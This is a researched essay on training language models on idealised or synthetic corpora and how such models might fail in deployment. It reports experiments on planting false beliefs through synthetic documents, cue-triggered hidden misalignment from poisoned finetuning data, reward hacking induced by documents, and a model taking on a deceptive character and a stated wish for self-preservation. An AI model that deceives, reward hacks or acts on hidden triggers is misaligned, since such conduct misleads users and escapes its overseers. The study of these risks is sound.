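# What happens when a language model trained on an idealised world is deployed in the real one

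## What is an idealised training corpus, and why would anyone use one?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text, and it gets most of its abilities from its training text, called the corpus. An idealised corpus shows the world, or artificial intelligence, as better than it is. Developers can make one by leaving out bad things, adding good things, or writing about an invented world as though it existed. Some already do this on a small scale, hoping that a model trained on text about well-behaved AIs will behave well itself. Once deployed, the model deals with real people, some of whom lie to it, and what it learned in training may not match what it encounters.

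### How a language model is made

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns from a very large corpus, mostly web pages, to predict the next token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. Midtraining continues this for a shorter time on selected text or on text that another model wrote. The result is still a base model, which will continue a recipe, an argument or a contract but has no settled character of its own. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations and then use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

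Post-training uses far less text than the stages before it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a set of models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which is small by current standards. They used 500 billion tokens for pretraining and another 50 billion for midtraining. For post-training they used 2.15 million conversations, plus 270,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer. The conversations came to about 4 billion tokens, less than one percent of the earlier total. Leading laboratories add kinds of reinforcement learning that Tice and colleagues left out, so the proportions there will differ.

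The training corpus determines what a model knows, and it also affects how the model behaves. To predict text well, a model has to predict what different kinds of characters will do next, including AIs. When a developer later gives the model the role of "an AI assistant", its initial predictions about how that character acts come from what the corpus contained about AIs. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of good and bad conduct that a base model predicts from an AI before post-training begins.

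A model can learn a behaviour from a description of it, without any demonstration. *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it combined the two statements and replied in German.

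### Three ways to idealise a corpus

The simplest way to idealise a corpus is to leave things out. For one of their models, Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI from the whole corpus, along with hostile portrayals of intelligent non-humans such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text to keep the corpus the same size. Other filters target dangerous technical knowledge, such as information about biological weapons. The pages left after filtering are all genuine, but the corpus is distorted by what is missing.

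A developer can also add to a corpus without changing what is already in it, as Anthropic has done with its model Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had a model write plainly fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the character it wants Claude to have. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and found that it misbehaved less in tests. They report that training on documents of this general kind is now one of the steps in aligning Claude.

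Invention goes further, usually through synthetic document finetuning (SDF). SDF continues a model's training on many synthetic documents, which a language model has written as training data to support one chosen claim, character or picture of the world. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it in *Believe It or Not* to plant false facts in a model, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F).

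The researchers began with a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. A language model then listed types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, listed ideas for each type, wrote the documents, and criticised and revised them. The researchers added a short marker to the start of each document and mixed 40,000 of them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then trained a finished assistant model on the mixture to predict the next token, as in pretraining. Without the marker and the web pages, the model was too prone to mention the planted claim when asked about something else.

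*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used the same kind of pipeline to describe something closer to an idealised world. The paper is about reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a scoring system to get a high score without doing the intended task. In the invented documents, people have come to see reward hacking by AIs as helpful to safety, and Anthropic runs a project that trains models to do it so that it can find weak spots in its scoring. The corpus had about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used a smaller number, 10,000 documents for each fact.

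SDF is a procedure, and the documents it uses can be true. For example, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing their "spec", a developer's written account of how a model should behave. Adding and inventing are also hard to separate. A model that has read a lot of fiction may recognise a story about a kind robot as fiction, but a news report about a kind robot that never existed is a false statement about the world. Tice and colleagues added documents of both kinds.

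### Why developers would want this

The best-known argument comes from Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who posts as TurnTrout. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), he pointed out that models learn from text in which people predict that powerful AI will have bad goals. A model that learns to predict such text may become more likely to adopt those goals, which would help make the predictions come true. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies at small scale, and then persuade an industry laboratory to try the best ones on a large model. The remedies were to filter out the pessimistic text, label it, or give extra weight to text about AI going well. He added that developers should change the training data and that pessimists should keep saying what they think.

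There is some evidence that the mechanism is real. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but gave no examples. The models then reward hacked more or less, depending on the documents. The researchers describe this work as preliminary. A reader commenting on Turner's post quoted Anthropic's report on Claude 4, which describes an early version of the model that sometimes referred to "Jones Foods" as though it were a real company involved in its training. Jones Foods is a fictional chicken producer from an Anthropic experiment on deceptive AI, and transcripts of that experiment had ended up in the training text. According to Transformer, the early model at times also took on the deceptive character, and Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove it.

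None of this shows how large the effect is in an ordinary corpus, and Turner himself told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes scenarios of AI going badly, so it has an obvious interest in the question. It replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025) that one more story adds very little to the thousands that already exist about good and bad AIs, and the millions about good and bad people. That is a fair defence of writing one more story, but it doesn't settle whether all such stories together have an effect. The group accepted that if they do, companies should clean their data.

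Two objections from readers of Turner's post are more fundamental. The first is that a capable enough model would work out deception for itself, whatever its developers had removed. Turner answered that this misses his point, which is that training should not push the model towards deceiving. The model can still know about deception, just as a model trained on more mathematics than code becomes more mathematical but still knows that code exists. This is a good answer for a filter that removes one topic. It is a much weaker defence of a corpus in which nobody, human or machine, ever deceives anyone, because a model trained on that corpus really is ignorant of deception.

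The second objection is that the bad behaviour may not come only from stories about AI. Turner had cited an analysis that traced a model's stated wish to keep running back to the training texts that contributed most to it. The top text was a script about HAL 9000, but a reader found that the second described a man dying of thirst in the wilderness, watching a snake, with no AI in the scene. If a model can learn self-preservation from a text like that, removing stories about AI from the corpus will not eliminate it.

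In *Motivating Alignment of LLM-Powered Agents* (2024), the AI engineer Roger Dearnaley argued that language models learn to imitate people, and that people are not safe examples for a very powerful AI to follow. Humans evolved to cooperate, but also to lie and grab power when it pays. Police, courts and salaries keep this in check among people of similar ability, but would do little to restrain an AI far cleverer than the police. A powerful AI needs a selflessness that hardly any human has shown, so the training corpus contains few examples of it, and Dearnaley proposed writing more as fiction.

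He requires the AI character in these stories to be more capable and more moral than nearly everyone around it, and to value its own survival only as a means of helping others. It must never malfunction or rebel, and the plot must never cast doubt on its motives. If it has a powerful enemy, the enemy cannot be another AI, since that would set a bad example. The human characters can be as flawed as the writer likes. He admits that such AI characters tend to ruin a plot. He also estimated that commissioning enough novels for a model of GPT-4's size would cost around $10 billion, roughly a hundred times the claimed cost of training GPT-4.

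Dearnaley's later essay, *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (2024), explains why he would not rely on post-training to prevent bad behaviour. Post-training makes a bad behaviour less likely but leaves the model able to produce it. He cites a theoretical result that a suitable prompt can then bring the behaviour back, however rare it has become. Developers can at most make the necessary prompt longer. A behaviour the model never learned would be much harder to elicit.

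Aaron Silverbook proposed a cheaper way to get the novels, by having a language model write them. In a funding pitch, *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, he guessed that a training set of a trillion words might hold a billion words of fiction about AI, with the AI misbehaving in about 70% of it. That would leave 300 million words about friendly AI. A language model could write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, so he reckoned that he could double the amount of friendly fiction for about $7,000. He received a grant of $5,000.

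The result, which Silverbook described in *Silicon Morality Plays* (2025), was a corpus of 5,000 AI-written novels. Models wandered when they made up their own plots, so he gave them existing ones to follow. About 2,000 came from summaries of popular public-domain books, and the other 3,000 from a collection of plot summaries called WikiPlots, with three random storytelling tropes added to each. One of the novels is *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion who stays helpful to the end. A second corpus followed, about an angel-like being with a new name. By Silverbook's own figures, doubling the amount of friendly-AI fiction would still leave it at less than a tenth of one percent of a trillion-word training set, so scattering novels across the internet will not have much effect. Giving them directly to people who train models might, and Tice and colleagues used stories from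 his project in some of their midtraining experiments.

### From one percent of the corpus to all of it

Tice and colleagues' main experiment is at the mild end. They added 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents to the 500 billion in pretraining, and 500 million to the 50 billion in midtraining, or about 1% in each case. In these documents, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes the right action, and the text explains why it rejected the wrong one. With the documents added, the base model chose the misaligned action on 9% of test questions, down from 45%. The other 99% of the corpus was ordinary web text, including material about fraud, war and killer robots, so the model still saw almost everything that an ordinary model sees.

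A fully idealised corpus exists only as a thought experiment, and the fullest version is in Dearnaley's "Bitter Lesson" essay. He imagines an entirely synthetic corpus in which every intelligent being, real or fictional, wants the same one thing. If that thing were to make paperclips, a model trained on the corpus would know how to imitate only paperclip-makers, and anyone who wanted it to play another part would first have to explain that other motives are possible. By the same reasoning, a corpus in which everyone wants the well-being of all humanity should produce a thoroughly benevolent model.

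Dearnaley calls this "a very bad plan" because real people do not put the well-being of all humanity first, so the corpus could not contain a realistic human being. The model would care about humans without ever having seen what they are like. When it encountered real people, it might badly misunderstand them, take them for impostors, try to change their nature, or not forgive them. He proposes instead to portray humans as they are, including their selfishness and crime, and to idealise only the AIs, with labels in the text to distinguish the two.

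No one appears to have published an attempt to train a capable model entirely on a utopian corpus, and the expense alone would deter most researchers. Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion tokens of synthetic text for their experiments, and replacing the entire corpus of even one of their small models would take fifty times that. Most of the evidence therefore comes from milder cases, where the training text still includes descriptions of the real world that can correct whatever the developers added.

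Once deployed, a model trained on an idealised corpus could go wrong in five ways. It could act on false beliefs about the world. It could fail to recognise harm because it learned too little about it. It could trust people and messages it should suspect. The good values in its training stories might not carry over to real tasks. Or it could discover that its developers had misled it, and stop relying on the other things they taught it.

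The evidence on all five is indirect. Experiments with implanted facts test how persistent a false picture is, but usually one fact at a time. Experiments with filtered corpora show what else a model loses when a topic is removed, but the rest of the real world stays in the data. Vintage models, trained only on text written before a chosen date, are a useful comparison because the world they learned about no longer exists, though that world was not ideal. Deployed agents, which carry out tasks for real users with real tools, had ordinary training and have encountered real liars. Their mistakes give some idea of how hard the world is even for a model trained on text about its worst side.

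## What exactly changes between the training text and the real world?

All five failures begin with a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the situations it is used in. Every deployed model faces some shift, if only because events continue after its training text ends. An idealised corpus adds a shift that its developers chose. The damage from this added shift depends on what differs, and some differences are much easier to correct than others.

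### Three kinds of shift

Let X stand for the situation in front of the model, such as a message from a user, and Y for the right answer to some question about it, such as whether the message is honest. Write P(X) for how often each situation occurs, and P(Y | X) for the probability of each answer given the situation. The frequency of each pair is then

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y).

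*Shift Happens* (2021) counts any change in P(X, Y) as a shift. The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the usual definitions.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), is different in deployment, but P(Y | X) is the same. For example, an idealised corpus might contain very few burglaries. Burglary will come up more often in deployment than it did in training, but the right advice to a victim is the same in both worlds. The model may answer these questions less well because it saw few examples, though nothing it learned is false.

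In prior probability shift, also called label shift, the base rates, P(Y), change while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, deceptive messages read the same in the corpus as in the real world, but are much rarer in the corpus. P(Y | X) usually changes as a result, so a model that judges the messages in its corpus perfectly will misjudge identical messages outside it.

In concept shift, the relation between the situation and the right answer changes. The planted claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F is a simple case, because the same question has a different right answer in each world. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, since no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation it is trying to learn. A developer who invents a world creates concept shift on purpose, while one who leaves things out mostly changes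 the inputs and the base rates.

A deployed model may not be able to tell which kind of shift it is facing. If it sees more suspicious-looking messages than it expected, there may be more liars, or honest people may write differently from the people in its corpus. It should trust each such message less in the first case but change nothing in the second. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under the paper's assumptions, prior probability shift and covariate shift cannot be distinguished using data alone.

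### A wrong base rate, worked through

Some invented numbers show how far a wrong base rate can mislead a model that reasons perfectly. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 in the corpus is deceptive, against 1 in 50 in deployment. Suppose too that some warning sign, perhaps a demand for secrecy, is 100 times likelier in a deceptive request than in an honest one, in both places. Bayes' theorem gives the odds of deception after seeing the sign as the odds before it, multiplied by 100:

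In the corpus: 1/9,999 × 100 ≈ 0.01, a probability of about 1%.

In deployment: 1/49 × 100 ≈ 2.04, a probability of about 67%.

The model is nearly certain that the request is honest, even though it is twice as likely to be deceptive as honest. The model weighs the sign correctly, and its only error is in the prior probability it starts from.

Anyone who knows both base rates can correct the model's answer by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the deployment odds to the corpus odds. Here that ratio is (1/49) ÷ (1/9,999) ≈ 204, so odds of 0.01 become 2.04. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) derives the version for any number of classes, which multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to one. *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (2018) credits Saerens and colleagues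 with showing in 2002 how to adapt a classifier to a label shift without knowing the new base rates in advance, provided that its probabilities were well calibrated on the training data.

That works for a classifier that outputs a number. A language model that books flights and answers emails never outputs odds of deception, so there is no obvious place to apply the factor of 204.

Log loss measures how costly the error is. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and next-token training works by reducing it. A model that goes by the corpus base rate alone has an excess loss in deployment of

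0.02 × log₂(0.02/0.0001) + 0.98 × log₂(0.98/0.9999) ≈ 0.12 bits per request.

That is small enough to overlook in an average score. But on the few requests that carry the warning sign, where the error matters, the same calculation gives an excess of about 3.6 bits.

### When the corpus contains none at all

Evidence can overcome a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Two independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 100, bring the odds to almost even, and a third raises the probability to 99%. But no finite amount of evidence can raise a base rate of zero, because zero multiplied by any finite number is still zero.

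Dennis Lindley coined the name "Cromwell's rule" for the advice to avoid this trap. *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell* (2008) gives the example of a drunk who claims to predict coin tosses. Someone who starts out certain that this is impossible will still think so after any number of correct predictions. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains this in terms of log odds, where each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a finite amount. The warning sign adds about 6.6 bits, about half of the 13.3 needed to bring a probability of 1 in 10,000 up to even odds. A probability of zero starts infinitely far below even odds, so no finite amount of evidence can raise it.

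A real language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so the trap doesn't arise in this literal form. It can still arise in the explanations available to the model. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treat a language model as a system that infers the hidden "concept" behind a document, such as the pattern of a short biography, and predicts from that. They prove that the model can settle on the right concept from examples in a prompt, but they have to assume that this concept is among those behind the training text and has a prior probability above zero.

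If nobody in the training text lies for gain, the model may be unable to consider that a user is lying for gain. It would then have to pick the best of the other explanations, perhaps that the user is confused or joking. A capable model might still form the idea of a lie from related ones such as error, secrecy and self-interest. The proof, which concerns a much simplified kind of text, doesn't settle whether it would.

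### How much error can a new domain cause?

There is a well-known theorem about taking a model from one domain to another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a rule h that sorts cases into two classes, which a learner has chosen from a set H of candidate rules. With S for the source domain, where training happens, and T for the target domain, where the rule will be used, they prove that with high probability

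ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½D(S, T) + C + λ.

The left side is the rule's error rate in the target domain, and ε_S(h) is its error rate in the source.

D(S, T) measures how different the domains are, counting only differences that matter to the candidate rules. Two rules from H may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and D is twice the largest difference in disagreement rate over all pairs of rules. We can estimate D from unlabelled cases sampled from both domains.

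C accounts for the finite size of those samples and shrinks as they grow. It equals 4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m), where m is the number of cases sampled from each domain, v measures how flexible the set H is, and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

λ is the lowest total error, adding both domains together, that any single rule in H can achieve. When λ is large, no rule does well in both places, and training on the source has little hope of producing a good rule for the target.

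This bound is little help with cases that never appeared in training. Suppose the source contains no deceptive requests. One rule is to trust everybody, and another is to trust everybody except liars. The two rules always agree in the source, so training gives no reason to prefer either. If every request in the target is deceptive, the rules can disagree on all of them. Half of D is then 1, so the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 100%.

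If deceptive requests make up 2% of the target and the rest is unchanged, half of D is only 0.02. The bound still permits a rule that believes every liar, because that rule's error rate on the target is exactly 2%. λ could be zero throughout, since a rule that handles both domains exists, but the learner may still have picked the one that believes every liar.

The usual correction for covariate shift doesn't help here either. It weights each training example by how much more common that kind of case is in the target than in the source, so it can't make up for cases that have no training examples. The theorem is also about binary classifiers, so it applies to language models only by analogy.

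### Coping with many shifts takes a causal model

A model might handle situations its training data didn't cover if it has learned something general enough. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that keeps its regret low across a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best possible policy. A causal model describes what causes what, and so also what would happen if someone intervened to change part of the system. As regret goes to zero, the learned model becomes exact. They also prove the converse, that such a model is enough to find low-regret policies.

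The proof uses what the agent decides when told that a certain mixture of interventions has changed its environment. The proportions of the mixture are varied until the decision switches. The switching point gives information about how the interventions affect the outcome, and enough of these points determine both the causal links and their probabilities.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The correlations from the old ward no longer hold, and the doctor cannot experiment on the patients. To judge who is at risk, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

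Observation alone often leaves causes undetermined. In their example of a simple prediction task, even unlimited data on two variables does not in general show which causes the other. An idealised corpus could make this worse. Suppose that official letterheads in the corpus always go with honest requests. The letterhead might guarantee honesty, or honest officials might just happen to use it. A model can't tell which if nobody in the corpus ever forges one, and it needs to know once forgers turn up. (A similar ambiguity about what to aim for produces goal misgeneralisation, where a model keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training.)

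The theorem supports only limited conclusions about idealised corpora. It covers only decisions that don't alter the environment, and agents that cope with interventions on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt say that selection biases and changes to the set of variables do not fit naturally into their framework. Filtering a corpus is a form of selection, and deceit is arguably a new variable to a model that has never read about it. The theorem also identifies what a robust agent must know, but it doesn't show that any particular corpus, idealised or ordinary, would teach it.

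The sequel, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), gives a weaker guarantee about rare events. It proves a similar result for agents that pursue goals with many steps, but the permitted error for an unlikely event is large relative to the event's probability. If an event follows some action once in 10,000 times, the bound allows an error of 0.0014 in the agent's estimate, which is 14 times the true probability, even when the agent performs as well as possible on goals of up to 101 steps. An agent can therefore be highly competent by this standard and still treat the event as something that never happens.

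### One corpus, two worlds

The discussion so far has assumed that a model carries a single picture of the world from training into use. That is too simple for a language model. If the corpus mixes idealised and ordinary documents, the best way to predict the next token is to work out which kind of document this is and continue accordingly. In the framework of Xie and colleagues, the model averages over the possibilities:

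P(answer | prompt) = P(ideal | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, ideal) + P(ordinary | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, ordinary).

Learning two worlds becomes a problem when the cues that distinguish them are missing or point to the wrong one. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that aren't told which world they are in. They prove that if two worlds call for incompatible actions in the same visible situation, any agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memory contents in each. Suppose the agent always reaches that situation early on and falls short of the best possible performance by a tenth of the gap in value between right and wrong actions. The two distributions of memory contents must then differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

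In the example of deceptive requests, suppose that 99% of the corpus is ordinary text, with deception in 1 request in 50, and 1% is idealised, with deception in 1 in 10,000. If nothing about a request suggests either kind of text, the warning sign still raises the model's probability of deception to 67%, as it would without the idealised text. But suppose the request also has a feature that has no bearing on honesty and is 100 times more common in the idealised documents. The model's probability of being in the idealised world is then about half, and its probability of deception falls to 50%. If the feature is 10,000 times more common, the probability of deception falls to 3%. Documents that a language model wrote to one developer's brief probably have many such features, and a dishonest user who found one could put it in a request.

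Trained models do respond to cues like this. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training. They then gave a 1.6-billion-parameter model a set of commonsense questions. It got 60.9% right when the
 prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Invented addresses could also raise its scores.

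Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a finetuned model's bad behaviour can stay hidden until a prompt contains a particular cue. They finetuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. In another experiment, they finetuned a model on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and computer code containing security holes. Even when the insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard test questions, but 25% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked to format them as Python code.

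These experiments planted bad behaviour in finished models, whereas an idealised corpus is meant to produce good behaviour. Still, they make it plausible that good behaviour could also depend on cues, and that a model could pass tests that resemble its idealised documents but act differently elsewhere.

Labelling the two kinds of text, as Slocum and colleagues did with their marker, gives the model an explicit cue, but the model can do worse when the label is missing. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on sequences from artificial grammars, with or without labels showing which rules had produced each sequence, then tested them without labels. Given the first five tokens of a sequence, a model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, and one trained with full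 labels never did. Given 25 tokens, the two did about equally well. A model that has learned to rely on labels may therefore do worst with short unlabelled prompts, which many users type.

### One percent of the corpus, or all of it

Adding a little idealised text looks much safer than using a wholly idealised corpus, according to the mixture argument. Tice and colleagues left the ordinary text in place when they added their 1% of documents, and this worked better than removing text. The model trained on filtered text chose the misaligned action on 31% of the main test questions, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no documents, the figures were 22% and 6%.

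A model may not learn anything from 1% of its corpus. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and found sharp thresholds. A 410-million-parameter model remembered almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the corpus, but about 80% of the facts in them at 40%. At a 20% share, longer training did not help a smaller model, even after it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. The researchers attribute the thresholds to a model's limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever reduces the loss most. Larger models have lower thresholds. Tice and colleagues' documents probably had an effect despite their small share because they all taught one pattern, whereas each biography is a separate set of facts.

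If a developer kept 1% realistic text in an otherwise idealised corpus as a precaution, the same effect could make it ineffective. Particular facts about how frauds work or which institutions fail are more like biographies than a single pattern, so a small model might learn hardly any of them.

Ben-David and colleagues give a rough measure of the difference between the two corpora. If a learner gives weight α to errors on target cases and 1 − α to errors on source cases, the gap between this weighted error and the true target error is at most 1 − α times the distance between the domains, ½D + λ. If we treat ordinary web text as an approximate sample of the real world, a corpus with 1% idealised text has an α of 0.99, and the gap is at most 1% of that distance. For a wholly idealised corpus, α is zero and the gap can be as large as the full distance.

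The formula for two worlds also loses its second term, so even a strong cue in the prompt can't switch the model to an ordinary world it never learned. The model would have to learn that world later, in post-training or in the conversation, despite everything it had read before.

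## Does the model correct its picture of the world when the evidence contradicts it?

A model with a false picture of the world will meet evidence against it as soon as people start using it. It might update its answers to fit the evidence, hold to what it learned and explain the evidence away, or treat the evidence as fiction, a hoax or a test. Researchers and users have seen all three, sometimes from the same model. They saw them in models trained only on old text, models with planted falsehoods, and ordinary models whose training text had gone out of date.

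### Models that have read nothing recent

Vintage models, which are trained only on old text, are the nearest thing to a model trained on a different world. In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented the largest one they knew of. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

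The researchers tested how far later history departs from talkie's predictions by measuring the model's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". They defined surprise as the model's log loss on a description divided by the description's length in bytes. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most noticeably for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

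Most of this rise probably comes from what the vintage models had never read, rather than from recent events being harder to describe in predictable words. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) checked this in *A Language Model from 1913*, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Their vintage model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Its average surprise was 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for events after it. Talkie's rose from 1.14 to about 1.6. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed no such rise across the decades.

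Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin did better on knowledge questions, but the gap roughly halved when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly on language understanding and numeracy. So a model can lack almost a century of history and still sound competent, and users can't tell from its fluency that its picture of the world is wrong.

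Talkie can use some information that its corpus lacked. Given a few Python functions as examples, it sometimes wrote a correct new one, although digital computers did not exist in 1930. In its best effort, it was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. This is an easy kind of learning from evidence, because nothing in talkie's corpus contradicted Python.

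The same projects show how hard it is to keep later text out of a training corpus. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, yet an earlier, smaller talkie could name the president of 1936 and some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version learned a little about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to library records, which may date a long-running series by its first volume. The likely sources were a late volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, begun in 1882, and one of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, begun in 1789.

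These leaks were small. In Luo and colleagues' test, the conversational version of talkie showed some knowledge of 53% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. But filtering by date is easy. Library records have no field for whether a book mentions cruelty, so a developer who wanted to remove all cruelty from a corpus would have to judge every passage. Luo and colleagues add that their test would miss leaked modern social values, which are much harder to detect than knowledge of a specific event.

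Post-training is another way for outside information to leak into a model. Levine and colleagues built talkie's first example conversations from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other period books, but then used a modern Claude model to score its answers. After this stage, the smaller talkie wrote in listicles. A utopian model that learned conversation from modern judges or real users would also pick up something of the real world, though nobody could predict which parts.

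A model may be able to represent another world well without being trained only on text from that world. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) draws 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question asks for an answer that fits a particular source, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. Talkie did best among the open models when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to authentic and unsuitable answers. When the models had to write passages and dialogue, talkie's conversational version scored 33 out of 100, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a modern commercial model, scored 71. The commercial models have many other advantages over talkie, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the training text. Still, Astra's score suggests that a model trained on text about the modern world can write as if from a different one, which weakens the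 case for leaving the real world out of a model's training text so that it can portray a better one.

Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, but *Chronologic*, which appeared that September, covers only the 13-billion-parameter versions. In any case, surprise and recall measure what a model starts with, not what talkie would conclude after reading a week of modern newspapers. The best evidence on changing a model's beliefs comes from experiments that plant a false belief in an ordinary model and then challenge it.

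### How deep a planted belief goes

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They call a belief deep if it behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining, which means the model uses it in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents true statements.

The facts came in four grades of plausibility. The most plausible concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. The next were altered versions of events from before the cutoff, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. "Subtle" falsehoods were technical claims that sound reasonable, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. "Egregious" ones contradicted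 basic science or history, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square).

For comparison, the researchers tried two other ways to plant each fact. They argued for it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and they used mechanistic editing, which changes selected parameters directly. Prompting worked until somebody challenged the model, and mechanistic editing mostly failed to produce a coherent belief.

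The researchers tested whether a model would apply a planted fact by giving it work that depended on the fact without mentioning it. They asked the model with the false baking temperature to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. SDF models generally applied their planted facts. The main exceptions were the egregious facts, though the false law of gravity still affected one model's estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

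Another model was trained on invented documents in which traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to repair a trading program, it added a component based on this supposed effect and cited the research of Dr Elena Marconi, who exists only in those documents. The planted beliefs also appeared in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, though all the documents were in English.

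The researchers kept the number of texts at 40,000 and varied how many distinct prompts had generated them. Paraphrases of a single account were enough to make a model give the planted answer to a direct question, but diverse documents made it apply the fact much more widely. An idealised corpus would presumably be very diverse, since it has to teach a model about a whole world. Its errors would then affect the model's code, estimates and advice, as well as its answers to direct questions.

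### Argument fails where documents succeed

Slocum and colleagues next told the models, "You were just finetuned on something false", and instructed them to answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered the SDF models' belief in the false claim only slightly, but models that had the claim only in their prompt often abandoned it.

In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution. One planted fact was that the amendment passed by 52% to 48%. The SDF model repeated this false result after the warning. When another model spent several turns of a debate pointing out contradictions, the SDF model still defended the result, citing details from the invented documents such as unexpectedly high turnout in conservative rural counties.

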